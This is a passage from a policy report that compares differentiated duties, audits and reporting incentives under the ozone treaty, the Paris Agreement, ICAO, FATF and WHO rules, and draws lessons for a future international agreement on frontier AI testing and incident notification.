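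Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban proposed in the AI certification plan would face the same difficulty.

When a member misses a target, a committee of ten countries looks for the cause. Another government, the Secretariat or the country itself can refer the case. The committee may recommend help, a warning or the suspension of treaty privileges. In 1995, for example, Russia told the other members that it would not stop making CFCs on time. They supported international aid to close its plants, but also asked for regular data and restricted its exports. Russia ended production in 2000.

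The environmental campaign group EIA (2025) reviewed 122 countries with HFC data and found 14 above their baselines, despite the generous formula used to set them. Saint Lucia, one of the 14, received a deferral until its 2026 figures are available.

The Protocol's members have always relied on consensus. In July 2026, two Eastern European countries sought the same seat on the compliance committee. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an official told delegates that a vote to settle the matter would have been the first in the Protocol's 40-year history.

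### What the ozone treaty achieved

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. The Fund says its work removed about 510,000 tonnes of them in developing countries, weighted by the damage they do. Dividing all the money the Fund approved by that amount gives roughly $8.80 a kilogram, but the true figure is lower because some of the money paid for work on HFCs.

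The climate benefit is less certain. The Fund claims to have prevented greenhouse gas emissions at seven cents a tonne, based on 51.1 billion tonnes avoided between 1995 and 2021. But it also gives a figure of 2.2 billion tonnes for almost the same period, and the larger figure includes emissions that companies would have avoided without the Fund.

Money has become harder to raise. The Multilateral Fund's list shows that members agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, after three decades in which it had never reached $600 million. In Kigali, they agreed $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57 per cent of it. Donors could point to the Fund's unspent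 money, but if projects speed up, some countries may invoke the clause that links their duties to finance.

### The climate lists of 1992 and 1997

The UN climate convention of 1992 (UNFCCC) based its duties on "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries must help to limit climate change, but those that caused more of it and can afford more should do more. Developing countries stress responsibility for past emissions, because industrialised countries had been burning coal for two centuries. Rich countries usually prefer to stress ability to pay, which allows other countries' duties to grow with their economies.

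The convention applied the principle by listing countries according to their duties. The industrialised countries and the former communist states of Europe, listed in Annex I, had to lead in cutting emissions. The rich countries on a shorter list, Annex II, also had to provide money. All other countries had lighter duties, mainly to report and to adopt their own climate programmes.

In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for countries on the first list, which together were to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It set none for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

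The lists went out of date quickly. Mexico and South Korea joined the mostly rich OECD in the 1990s but stayed off Annex I. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006 and still had no target. The convention allows changes to the lists only if the country concerned agrees, and few governments volunteer for heavier duties.

The countries that stayed in Kyoto mostly met their targets, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990. The main problem was therefore that the treaty covered too small a share of the emissions that were growing, rather than a lack of compliance.

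Under the ozone treaty, too, some countries have kept developing-country status after growing richer. South Korea and Singapore, for example, still have this status under Article 5. This mattered less than in the climate treaty because every developing country had a final deadline, whatever happened to its income.

### National pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced fixed targets with national pledges, officially called "nationally determined contributions". Every member must submit one every five years and take steps towards it. Each government decides what to promise, and it does not break the treaty if it tries to meet its target but misses. Under the agreement, developed countries should still take the lead and must provide finance, but the text does not list which countries count as developed.

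This brought in nearly every country, but the cuts they pledged are too small. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports a UN analysis of pledges from 154 countries. Together they would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or by 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets, which often depend on foreign aid. A reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60 per cent from 2019 levels. The United States has left the agreement for a second time, which lowered the total.

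Expected warming has nevertheless fallen from more than 4°C, on some projections before Paris, to about 2.6°C if countries carry out their current plans. The figures are from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the presidency of COP31, the UN climate conference in Türkiye. The draft presents the fall as progress under the agreement, but cheap solar panels also contributed. The conference never adopted the text. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group blocked any wording on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused to accept a text without it.

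### How the Paris transparency rules work

Because governments choose their own targets, the agreement depends on information about what they do. Article 13 requires countries to submit biennial transparency reports. The first were due by the end of 2024, and the second are due on 31 December 2026. Each country must publish an inventory of its emissions and explain its progress towards its pledge. According to WRI's *Technical Details*, developed countries must also report the support they give, while developing countries "should" report what they need and receive. The least developed countries and small island states may choose when to report.

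A team of experts from other countries then compares the report with the rules in UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). The experts send the government questions, study its answers and let it comment on a draft before they publish their findings. They can point out that an inventory omits a source of methane, for example, and help the government work out what training would close the gap. They are not allowed to judge whether the national target is ambitious enough. Afterwards, the government answers questions from other countries in an open session.

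A developing country can claim flexibility on particular rules if it lacks the capacity to follow them. It must name the rule, explain the constraint and estimate when it will fix the problem. For example, the rules normally require data on seven greenhouse gases, but a country that needs flexibility may report on three. It could explain that its customs service does not yet record HFC imports and that it expects to have the figures by 2028. The reviewers cannot question its claim or its date, because the rules also require a "non-intrusive" process that respects sovereignty.

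This is more precise than the lists of 1992, because a government can meet most of the rules and ask for more time on one. But it can also postpone the date in every report, and only publicity discourages this. Members will review the rules for the first time by 2028, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), and could then ask whether countries kept to the dates they set themselves.

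### How many countries reported

*Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that 105 of the 195 parties had filed their reports two months after the first deadline, including the European Union and its 27 members. All 90 missing reports were due from countries outside Annex I. By 17 November 2026, 140 parties had filed, according to the COP31 draft. Experts had finished 112 reviews, and 80 countries had taken part in the open session.

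The Paris Agreement's compliance committee writes to governments that miss a deadline, but it cannot punish them. It opened 208 cases in 2025 over late reports and pledges. By July 2026, only 14 countries still owed mandatory reports, though 45 had yet to submit a new pledge, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Some of the governments that filed late would have done so without a letter, so the committee's effect is hard to measure.

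Reporting was a heavy burden for small administrations. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), more than 20 countries said they depended on a few trained officials, whose departure could leave nobody who understood the system. Similar numbers relied heavily on foreign consultants and complained about funding. Slow payments from the Global Environment Facility, the international fund that supports the reports, delayed some of the work. Small island states objected that the reporting software suited larger emitters. One country said that even the flexibility rules need clear guidance and technical support.

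But many governments also said that preparing the reports had improved coordination between ministries and taught officials to track their own policies. A report can therefore build capacity if permanent staff prepare it rather than consultants, who take much of the knowledge with them when they leave.

*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, calls the first round a solid start but finds that the public stage drew far less attention from governments and campaigners than the system's designers had hoped. This is a serious weakness because the system relies on publicity instead of penalties.

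### Climate finance, promised and delivered

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. They first reached that sum in 2022, according to The Financial Express' *Rich nations topped $100b climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. The OECD, which tracks the total, will not have figures for 2025 before 2027.

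The headline figure for 2024 combines $101.6 billion in public finance with $30.5 billion from private investors, according to eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. Most of the public share was loans, which countries must repay, whereas the ozone fund gives refrigerator factories grants that they keep. In *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, Eurodad, a network that campaigns on debt, questions how much of the money reaches the countries that need it most.

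The distribution supports that concern. OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7 per cent of the total, while most of the money went to middle-income countries. Only a quarter went to projects that help people adapt to climate change. Lenders prefer projects such as solar farms, which earn money to repay the loans.

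In 2024 governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. The COP31 draft put the needs in developing countries' own plans at $455 billion to $584 billion a year until 2030. Countries hoping for aid have an incentive to estimate high, but even a much lower figure would exceed what they now receive. Although the climate system mobilised as much money every 11 days in 2024 as the ozone fund has paid out since 1991, it has not produced better results.

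### Why differentiation worked better for ozone

The ozone treaty dealt with an industry that governments could identify. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. An agreement that changed what these companies sold could affect millions of consumers without asking them to give up refrigeration. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from billions of engines, boilers, farms and power stations.

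The companies also had, or soon developed, substitutes that they could sell at a profit. Families did not care which gas their refrigerators used as long as their food stayed cold. Replacing coal, by contrast, affects miners, railways, electricity prices and sometimes a government's main source of revenue, so poorer countries had more reason to fear that an early climate commitment would slow their growth.

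Costs were also easier to calculate under the ozone treaty. An engineer could visit a factory, list the machines to replace and get prices for them. Donors and recipients still argued, but over the same list of machines. An entire energy transition can't be priced this way, because its cost depends on future fuel prices and on what the country would have built anyway.

Scientists could also check official reports independently by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of one CFC were rising although its reported production had stopped, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. These checks are still incomplete, however. Measurements of HFC-23 still do not match official reports, and in November 2026 members failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

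American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone, because it would prevent so many skin cancers. A country with that much to gain will pay others to join. Differentiated duties helped turn rich countries' interest in cutting CFCs into a worldwide agreement, but they did not create that interest.

### Which parts could work for AI

Only a few companies train frontier AI models, just as only a few made most ozone-depleting chemicals. But without an agreed duty to test models before release, poorer countries have no common rule to adopt later.

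Some safety costs are as easy to calculate as the cost of converting a factory. Suppose an agreement requires each country to have a contact point that answers warnings day and night, which takes five specialists at $40,000 a year each. A country that already runs an emergency desk for cyberattacks may need only two more specialists, so its incremental cost is $80,000 a year. A fund could cover this cost and also pay for translating safety tests or training a regulator. A board with equal numbers of members from richer and poorer countries could approve the grants.

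The cost of losing access to a technology is much harder to calculate. If an agreement stopped the release of a strong open-weight model, a country would lose whatever its companies and hospitals would have built with it. In a $100 billion economy, losing 0.1 per cent of output would mean losing $100 million a year, and losing 1 per cent would mean losing $1 billion. Nobody could show which estimate was right, and each government would have a reason to claim the larger one. Donors would probably have to offer something specific instead, such as supervised access to a comparable model, and negotiate its value.

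A ten-year delay would also be dangerous for frontier AI. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so light users could wait while heavy users made most of the cuts. But ten years ago no language model could write a reliable page of text, and one dangerous model could do serious harm well before the delay ended. Grace periods make more sense for administrative duties, such as publishing annual reports or setting up a national testing office. A duty to test should apply from the day a country hosts a frontier developer. The threshold for light users should also be based on a country's total computing power rather than its computing power per person, or a populous country could host a leading developer and still qualify.

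An AI agreement could handle administrative duties as the Paris rules do, by letting a government name the requirement it cannot meet, explain why and give a date for meeting it. It could go further and let reviewers ask why a date had moved. The agreement could also suspend such a duty if promised help did not arrive, as the ozone treaty allows. Making the testing of frontier models conditional on help would be unwise, because a late payment from donors would allow a developer to skip a safety test.

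## What happens to a country that lets inspectors in or reports a danger?

A government that files a poor climate report under the Paris rules risks little more than awkward questions. In aviation, finance and health, a country can lose flights, loans or trade within days of bad news, and poorer countries have less money to absorb the loss. Officials who expect this have a reason to keep inspectors out or report late. Aviation audits usually lead to a plan to fix the problems and often to a better score. In finance, a country that cooperates can still lose money because it appears on a public list. The health rules have done least for countries that share samples and warnings, and governments have spent years trying to agree on a fairer exchange.

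### How aviation audits work

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for international flights. Each government, rather than ICAO, licenses its own airlines and inspects their aircraft. ICAO has audited the governments since 1999 and says it had audited 187 of them by January 2025.

Auditors examine eight "critical elements" of a country's safety system. Five are things the government sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with staff and money, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance. The other three are licensing companies and people, monitoring them afterwards, and making them fix problems. The auditors ask a standard list of questions on subjects such as pilot licensing and accident investigation. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal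 Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. If a government cannot show enough evidence that it meets a requirement, the auditors mark the answer unsatisfactory.

The result is a percentage called effective implementation:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that builds no aircraft can skip the questions about aircraft design. If 720 questions apply and 504 answers are satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent, and fixing 72 of the faults would raise that to 80 per cent. Anyone can look up a country's score and compare it with the world average on ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page.

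Every question in an ICAO audit counts equally, so a missing page in a manual lowers the score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safe flying. A country can also raise its overall score by improving its laws and documents. In western and central Africa, the average for aviation law rose from 68 to 83 per cent between 2014 and 2024, but the average for resolving safety problems rose only from 29 to 36 per cent. Resolving safety problems is harder than passing a law once, because the regulator has to pay inspectors every year and sometimes ground an airline with powerful owners.

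### What a "significant safety concern" triggers

ICAO declares a significant safety concern when a government lets a company that does not meet the minimum requirements keep using its licence or approval, and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. The government receives the full technical details so that it can correct the problem, and all other member states receive them so that they can decide for themselves what to do. The government must then report regularly on its progress.

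A country can lose business quickly when inspectors find a problem. In 2015, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, found that Thailand had certified airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO put a red flag beside the country's name on its website. The flag stayed until October 2017, while the Thai regulator re-examined its airlines. Even careful airlines lost business, because other countries could no longer rely on a Thai certificate.

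Under these rules, a government gains little by hiding a weakness, because outsiders will probably discover it. ICAO can send a mandatory request for information, and a government that fails to answer fully and on time may receive a finding against it, or even a significant safety concern. Foreign regulators can also inspect an airline's planes when they land abroad.

### No Country Left Behind and Nigeria's two scores

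ICAO began its "No Country Left Behind" campaign in 2014 to help governments that wanted to meet the standards but lacked the staff or money. Its main aim is for all states to gain the social and economic benefits of safe air transport, according to ICAO (2020). The help includes training, visiting experts and regional projects. A government draws up a corrective action plan with a separate fix for each fault. An ICAO team then checks the evidence, from headquarters or during a visit, and raises the country's score if the fixes are adequate. Small countries can also share inspectors through a regional organisation, but each government remains responsible for its own industry.

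Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in its 2023 ICAO audit. The score rose to 91.45 per cent after an ICAO team visited Abuja in April 2026 to check the corrections, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026), which credits the authorities with tracing the causes of the faults and following an ICAO-approved plan. It is unclear how much of the gain came from No Country Left Behind and how much from Nigeria's own spending. The team checked known faults and did not repeat the whole audit, so new weaknesses could still lower the next score.

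The first score drew harsh publicity. Aviation Metric's *Nigeria's NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%* reported that the regulator had missed a "pass mark" of 75 per cent and had to close many gaps within 60 or 90 days. Yet 70 per cent was above the world average of 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, and above the 60 per cent that ICAO's global safety plan had earlier treated as the threshold for effective oversight. Such headlines may make a minister regret letting the auditors in. But the same publicity gave Nigerian officials an argument for money and staff, and a way to show later that they had used both.

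Other African countries improved too. In about seven years to 2019, the number of African states scoring at least 60 per cent rose from 14 to 32, and the number of significant safety concerns fell from 21 to one, according to ICAO's *Implementation support*. But the gains do not always last. Among countries audited more than once since 2014, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by about 15.

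It is harder to show that the audits prevent crashes. ICAO compares fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. Actual accidents are far below that projection, but ICAO acknowledges that aircraft also became more reliable. BusinessDay's *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports* cites figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showing that Africa's accident rate fell from 12.13 per million flights in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025, still about six times the world average of 1.32. IATA also complained that many governments do not publish accident reports on time. Accident investigation is the lowest-scoring audit area worldwide, at 56 per cent. Some governments lack investigators, and others may prefer not to publish what went wrong, but the score does not distinguish between the two.

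### How a country gets onto the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It checks whether countries meet them through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries study a government's laws, visit for a few weeks and interview police, regulators and banks. The experts grade how well the laws meet the 40 standards and, separately, how well the system works in practice. A country whose law on hidden company owners fully meets the standard could still get a poor grade because nobody enforces it. FATF or one of its regional partners then discusses and publishes the experts' report.

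If the grades are poor, the country gets an observation period, normally a year, to fix the main faults. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. Countries that do not cooperate can end up on the blacklist, and FATF then asks other governments to take extra precautions or countermeasures against them. In principle this rewards cooperation, because a government that accepts a plan avoids the blacklist.

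The grey list can make banks wary, even though it does not restrict transactions. A Ugandan bank usually needs a correspondent bank, for example in New York, to make dollar payments for its customers. Suppose the New York bank earns $100,000 a year from the relationship, and the listing raises the annual cost of checking those payments from $60,000 to $120,000. The New York bank would then lose $20,000 a year by keeping the account, even if the Ugandan bank has done nothing wrong. Closing the account can hurt importers, charities and families who depend on money from abroad.

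### How much the grey list costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated the loss using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. The study started with 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, but missing data reduced the main sample to 81, of which 28 had been on the grey list.

The difficulty is that countries on the list differ from the rest. Investors may leave because of a weak currency or a global crisis, and the listing may only coincide with it. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, including combinations of interest rates, growth forecasts and credit ratings, which is far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a method called double-selection lasso, which works in three steps:

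1. A lasso regression predicts capital inflows from the control variables. It adds a penalty for large coefficients, which forces the coefficients of weak predictors to zero and so removes those variables.
2. A second lasso regression finds the variables that best predict whether a country is on the list.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of listing, using every control variable that either of the first two steps selected.

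The second step picks up variables that only weakly predict inflows but strongly predict listing, which could otherwise distort the estimate. In the main result, inflows were 7.6 per cent of GDP lower around the time of listing (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent.

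The percentages refer to quarterly GDP. For an economy that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, the estimate implies about $1.9 billion less foreign capital coming in each quarter, from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. The country would have had to repay some of that money, and its national income would not fall by the same amount. The shock is still severe, since only a quarter of the countries in the sample had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

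The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations involved a listing. The result shrank to 4.8 per cent when Kida and Paetzold used one quarter on each side of the announcement, and grew to 8.2 per cent when they used four. Control variables cannot fully separate the effect of the listing from that of the weaknesses that led to it. The earlier studies that the paper reviews found anything from no clear effect to a fall of 15 or 16 per cent in bank inflows.

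In a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller effect. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the same example. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date of publication. The two papers measure slightly different things, because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate what the formal listing adds after banks have already reacted to a bad evaluation. Their estimate therefore leaves out part of what a government stands to lose when the evaluators arrive.

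Lagarda and Verastegui's most worrying result for a cooperative government is that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost flows returned after FATF took a country off the list. A correspondent bank can close an account in an afternoon, but reopening it requires new checks and legal work, and a small market may not offer enough profit to justify them. Lagarda and Verastegui also caution that their results show financial pressure on listed countries but not a reduction in money laundering.

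### What listed countries object to

Listed countries complain about both the cost and the politics. FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018. Three years later, Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 tasks in its plan, but FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan. The next month, India's foreign minister told members of his party that their government had helped keep Pakistan on the list. Unlike Pakistan, India is a member of FATF, and Pakistani officials cited the remark as proof that the process was political. FATF could reply that the unfinished task, prosecuting leaders of terrorist groups listed by the UN, was a serious one. Pakistan left the list in October 2022.

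FATF's membership also gives critics a reason for suspicion. Kida and Paetzold name the 19 places on the grey list in February 2021, including Cambodia, Ghana, Senegal and Barbados. None was a FATF member. Large financial centres can handle far more criminal money than Barbados, but their governments helped write the standards and usually have enough lawyers and regulators to get acceptable grades. FATF has since listed some of its own members, including Türkiye and South Africa.

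Another objection is that the list encourages governments to satisfy evaluators instead of fighting crime. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. A small finance ministry may write rules against money laundering through art auctions because a standard requires it, while its few investigators have no time for the smuggling that causes most of the harm. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite evidence that aid and loans from international lenders fall after a listing, so the government has less money just when it has promised reforms.

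In October 2024, FATF changed how it chooses which countries to review first. Among countries with poor grades, it now gives priority to FATF members, countries on the World Bank's high-income list, and countries with a financial sector worth more than $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It will not give priority to a least developed country, a UN category for the poorest states, unless members agree that the country poses a significant risk. A least developed country that does enter the process may get two years to make progress before FATF can list it. FATF expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

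The change lets FATF consider how much harm a weak system can do abroad. A country with three small banks may have bad laws and still launder very little of the world's money. FATF's president told AML Intelligence that the reform was "raising the bar for the membership". Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a London research institute, wanted further changes, including higher standards for the financial centres that keep moving illicit money, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). The new round of evaluations began only in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, so it is too early to judge whether the list has become fairer.

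### The duty to report an outbreak

Every country undergoes aviation audits and mutual evaluations in turn, but when a disease breaks out, one government has to decide within hours whether to tell the world. The International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005 after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, require that government to report the outbreak. Almost every country has accepted the regulations, and their latest amendments have been in force since September 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025).

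A government must assess an unusual event within 48 hours of learning about it and then answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, it must report even a single case. The WHO can also use reports from doctors or the press and ask the government to confirm them, so a government that stays silent may not keep an outbreak secret for long.

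The fourth question reflects the risk that other countries will punish the one that reports. To limit this, the regulations require a government that restricts travel or trade more than the WHO recommends to have scientific reasons, choose the least restrictive measure that would work, and explain major restrictions to the WHO within 48 hours. But the WHO can only ask that government to reconsider. The country that reports has no right to compensation, and other governments face no penalty if their restrictions prove useless.

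### Why Indonesia stopped sending flu samples

Other countries need to hear about an outbreak, but vaccine makers also need the virus, or at least its genetic sequence. For decades, countries sent influenza samples to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which used them to track changes in the virus and prepare strains for vaccines. Countries that sent samples had no claim on the vaccines.

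By early 2007, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without telling her government. Indonesia would have had to buy the vaccine at the market price, and in a pandemic, richer countries would probably have bought most of the supply first. She stopped sending virus samples abroad and claimed that Indonesia had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory.

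Refusing to share samples was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians. Scientists abroad could no longer follow how the virus was changing in the worst-affected country, and a vaccine based on older samples might have worked less well. But the refusal worked diplomatically. Indonesia had shared samples for years without being promised any vaccines, and within months of its refusal, WHO members agreed to negotiate new terms.

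### The influenza deal of 2011

The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2011. It links samples to benefits through standard contracts. Laboratories in the WHO's network may use the samples on agreed terms, while a company outside the network must sign a contract with the WHO and choose its commitments from a list. A vaccine maker might, for example, promise to give the WHO at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced and set aside another 10 per cent at an affordable price. The WHO would distribute the doses according to need.

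Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution, which was set at half the network's running costs, or $28 million. Most of the money helps countries prepare for a pandemic, for example by training laboratory staff. A country that sends samples therefore gets some help even if no pandemic occurs.

The framework pays countries no royalties for their own samples, and the WHO could send the first vaccines made from an Indonesian sample elsewhere if another country needed them more. This avoids haggling over the price of a virus during an emergency. The company also signs a binding contract in advance, when it wants the sample, so its promise does not depend on goodwill once every government is bidding for doses.

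The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it did not apply to the coronavirus that appeared in 2019. Its contracts cover physical samples, but a laboratory can now recreate a virus from its published genetic sequence. A company may therefore be able to start work without requesting a sample, and so without signing a contract. No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether manufacturers would deliver or their governments would let the doses leave the country.

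### South Africa's reward for finding Omicron

South Africa entered the COVID-19 pandemic with excellent laboratories, partly because its scientists had studied HIV and tuberculosis for decades. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana noticed a coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, with an unusual number of mutations. South Africa told the WHO on 24 November and announced the discovery the next day, about two weeks after doctors collected the first samples. Scientists elsewhere could begin testing vaccines against the variant almost at once.

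The United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on the day South Africa reported the Omicron variant. The European Union, the United States and others followed within days. The bans came just before the Christmas season, when many foreign tourists visit. They also made it harder to fly in the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to keep studying the variant. President Cyril Ramaphosa called the restrictions unjustified, and his foreign ministry complained that the world was punishing South Africa for detecting variants quickly.

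Governments had some reason to impose the bans, because nobody yet knew how severe the illness was and even a short delay could have given hospitals time to prepare. But Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples taken before the Netherlands stopped flights from southern Africa. The variant was already spreading by other routes, and many countries that faced no ban had sequenced too few samples to find it. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December, when Omicron was spreading widely among Americans.

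The country with the best surveillance can therefore look like the most dangerous one. If two countries have 1,000 cases each, and one sequences 10 per cent of them while the other sequences none, only the first can report a new variant. A ban aimed at the reporting country gives its government a reason to sequence less and the other government a reason not to start.

### Where the pandemic agreement stands

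WHO members tried to write a fairer exchange into the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Countries would share pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, and would donate at least half of that share. The details were too contentious to settle, so members left them to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS).

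As of early December 2026, that annex is still unfinished. Negotiators missed their first deadline in May, as WHO (2026) announced, and the World Health Assembly gave them until May 2027. A ninth round of talks ended in Geneva on 13 November without a final text, though delegates said they had made significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will follow in January, February and March. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, as Third World Network explains. The agreement therefore binds no country yet, and a country that found a new variant like Omicron now would have no claim on vaccines under it.

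Negotiators disagree mainly about how to guarantee the benefits without slowing science. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares proposals from the African Group and the European Union. Both include binding contracts, a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, and existing databases of genetic sequences. They differ on who holds the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and when a user begins to owe benefits.

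Under the African proposal, states or regional hubs would keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or hub for access and another with the WHO for sharing benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. This would stop companies from downloading sequences for free. It could also make researchers wait for permission in the first days of an outbreak, when open data is most useful. An open database is faster but makes it harder to prove later that a company used a particular sequence and owes something for it.

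Countries also disagree about the contracts. Buder reports that more than 80 countries, mainly from Africa and a coalition called the Group for Equity, had proposed draft standard contracts by December 2025. They want these contracts in the annex. The alternative is to set minimum terms there and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, insists that standard contracts must be the "legal backbone" of the system. Individual contracts would be more flexible, but the WHO would have little bargaining power against a company whose vaccine everyone wanted. At the November talks, Indonesia said on behalf of the Group for Equity that its members did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Indonesia had stopped sending flu samples over the same complaint nearly 20 years earlier.

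At the September round, governments were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own framework (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A narrow definition would let some companies avoid sharing benefits, while a broad one could create paperwork for laboratories that study ordinary infections.

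### When honest reporting pays

A simple calculation shows how these rules affect a government's choice. Reporting a danger pays if:

help received + (chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it) > cost of reporting

Suppose reporting a danger would cost a country $300 million in lost travel and trade and bring it $50 million in help. If it hid the danger and others found out, it would lose $600 million. Reporting then pays only if the chance of discovery is above about 42 per cent. If other countries limited their restrictions so that reporting cost $100 million, a chance of just over 8 per cent would be enough. The figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out honest motives and the lives that an early warning might save. It also treats the government as a single decision-maker, although a minister who expects to leave office next year may care little about being caught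 in three years.

In this example, reducing the cost of reporting from $300 million to $100 million has the same effect as raising the help from $50 million to $250 million. Donors would find the first much cheaper, since they would only have to refrain from restrictions such as flight bans. But that is hard to promise, because a president who keeps flights open during a frightening outbreak takes a political risk at home, and the health regulations contain no penalty that would outweigh it. Help is easier to write into a contract, as was done under the influenza framework.

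Outsiders are probably less likely to discover an unreported AI incident than an unreported disease outbreak or aviation problem. A virus crosses borders, where foreign laboratories can sequence it, and foreign inspectors can examine an airliner on the runway. If an AI system in a ministry fails dangerously, only the ministry and the company that runs the model may have records of it. An agreement on AI incident notification would therefore have to rely more on helping countries that report and limiting the harm they suffer for reporting, at least until outsiders can better detect incidents themselves.

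A poorer country would also often be reporting a fault in somebody else's product. If a hospital in Nairobi found that an American or Chinese model gave dangerous drug doses in Swahili, Kenya would be in South Africa's position, the first to detect a danger that might already exist elsewhere. The developer could withdraw the service from Kenya, which would be cheaper than fixing it and would leave the hospital worse off for reporting the fault. Members could agree in advance that a developer must investigate a reported fault everywhere it offers the model and may not single out the country that reported it. If the service had to stop, a fund could pay for a temporary replacement.

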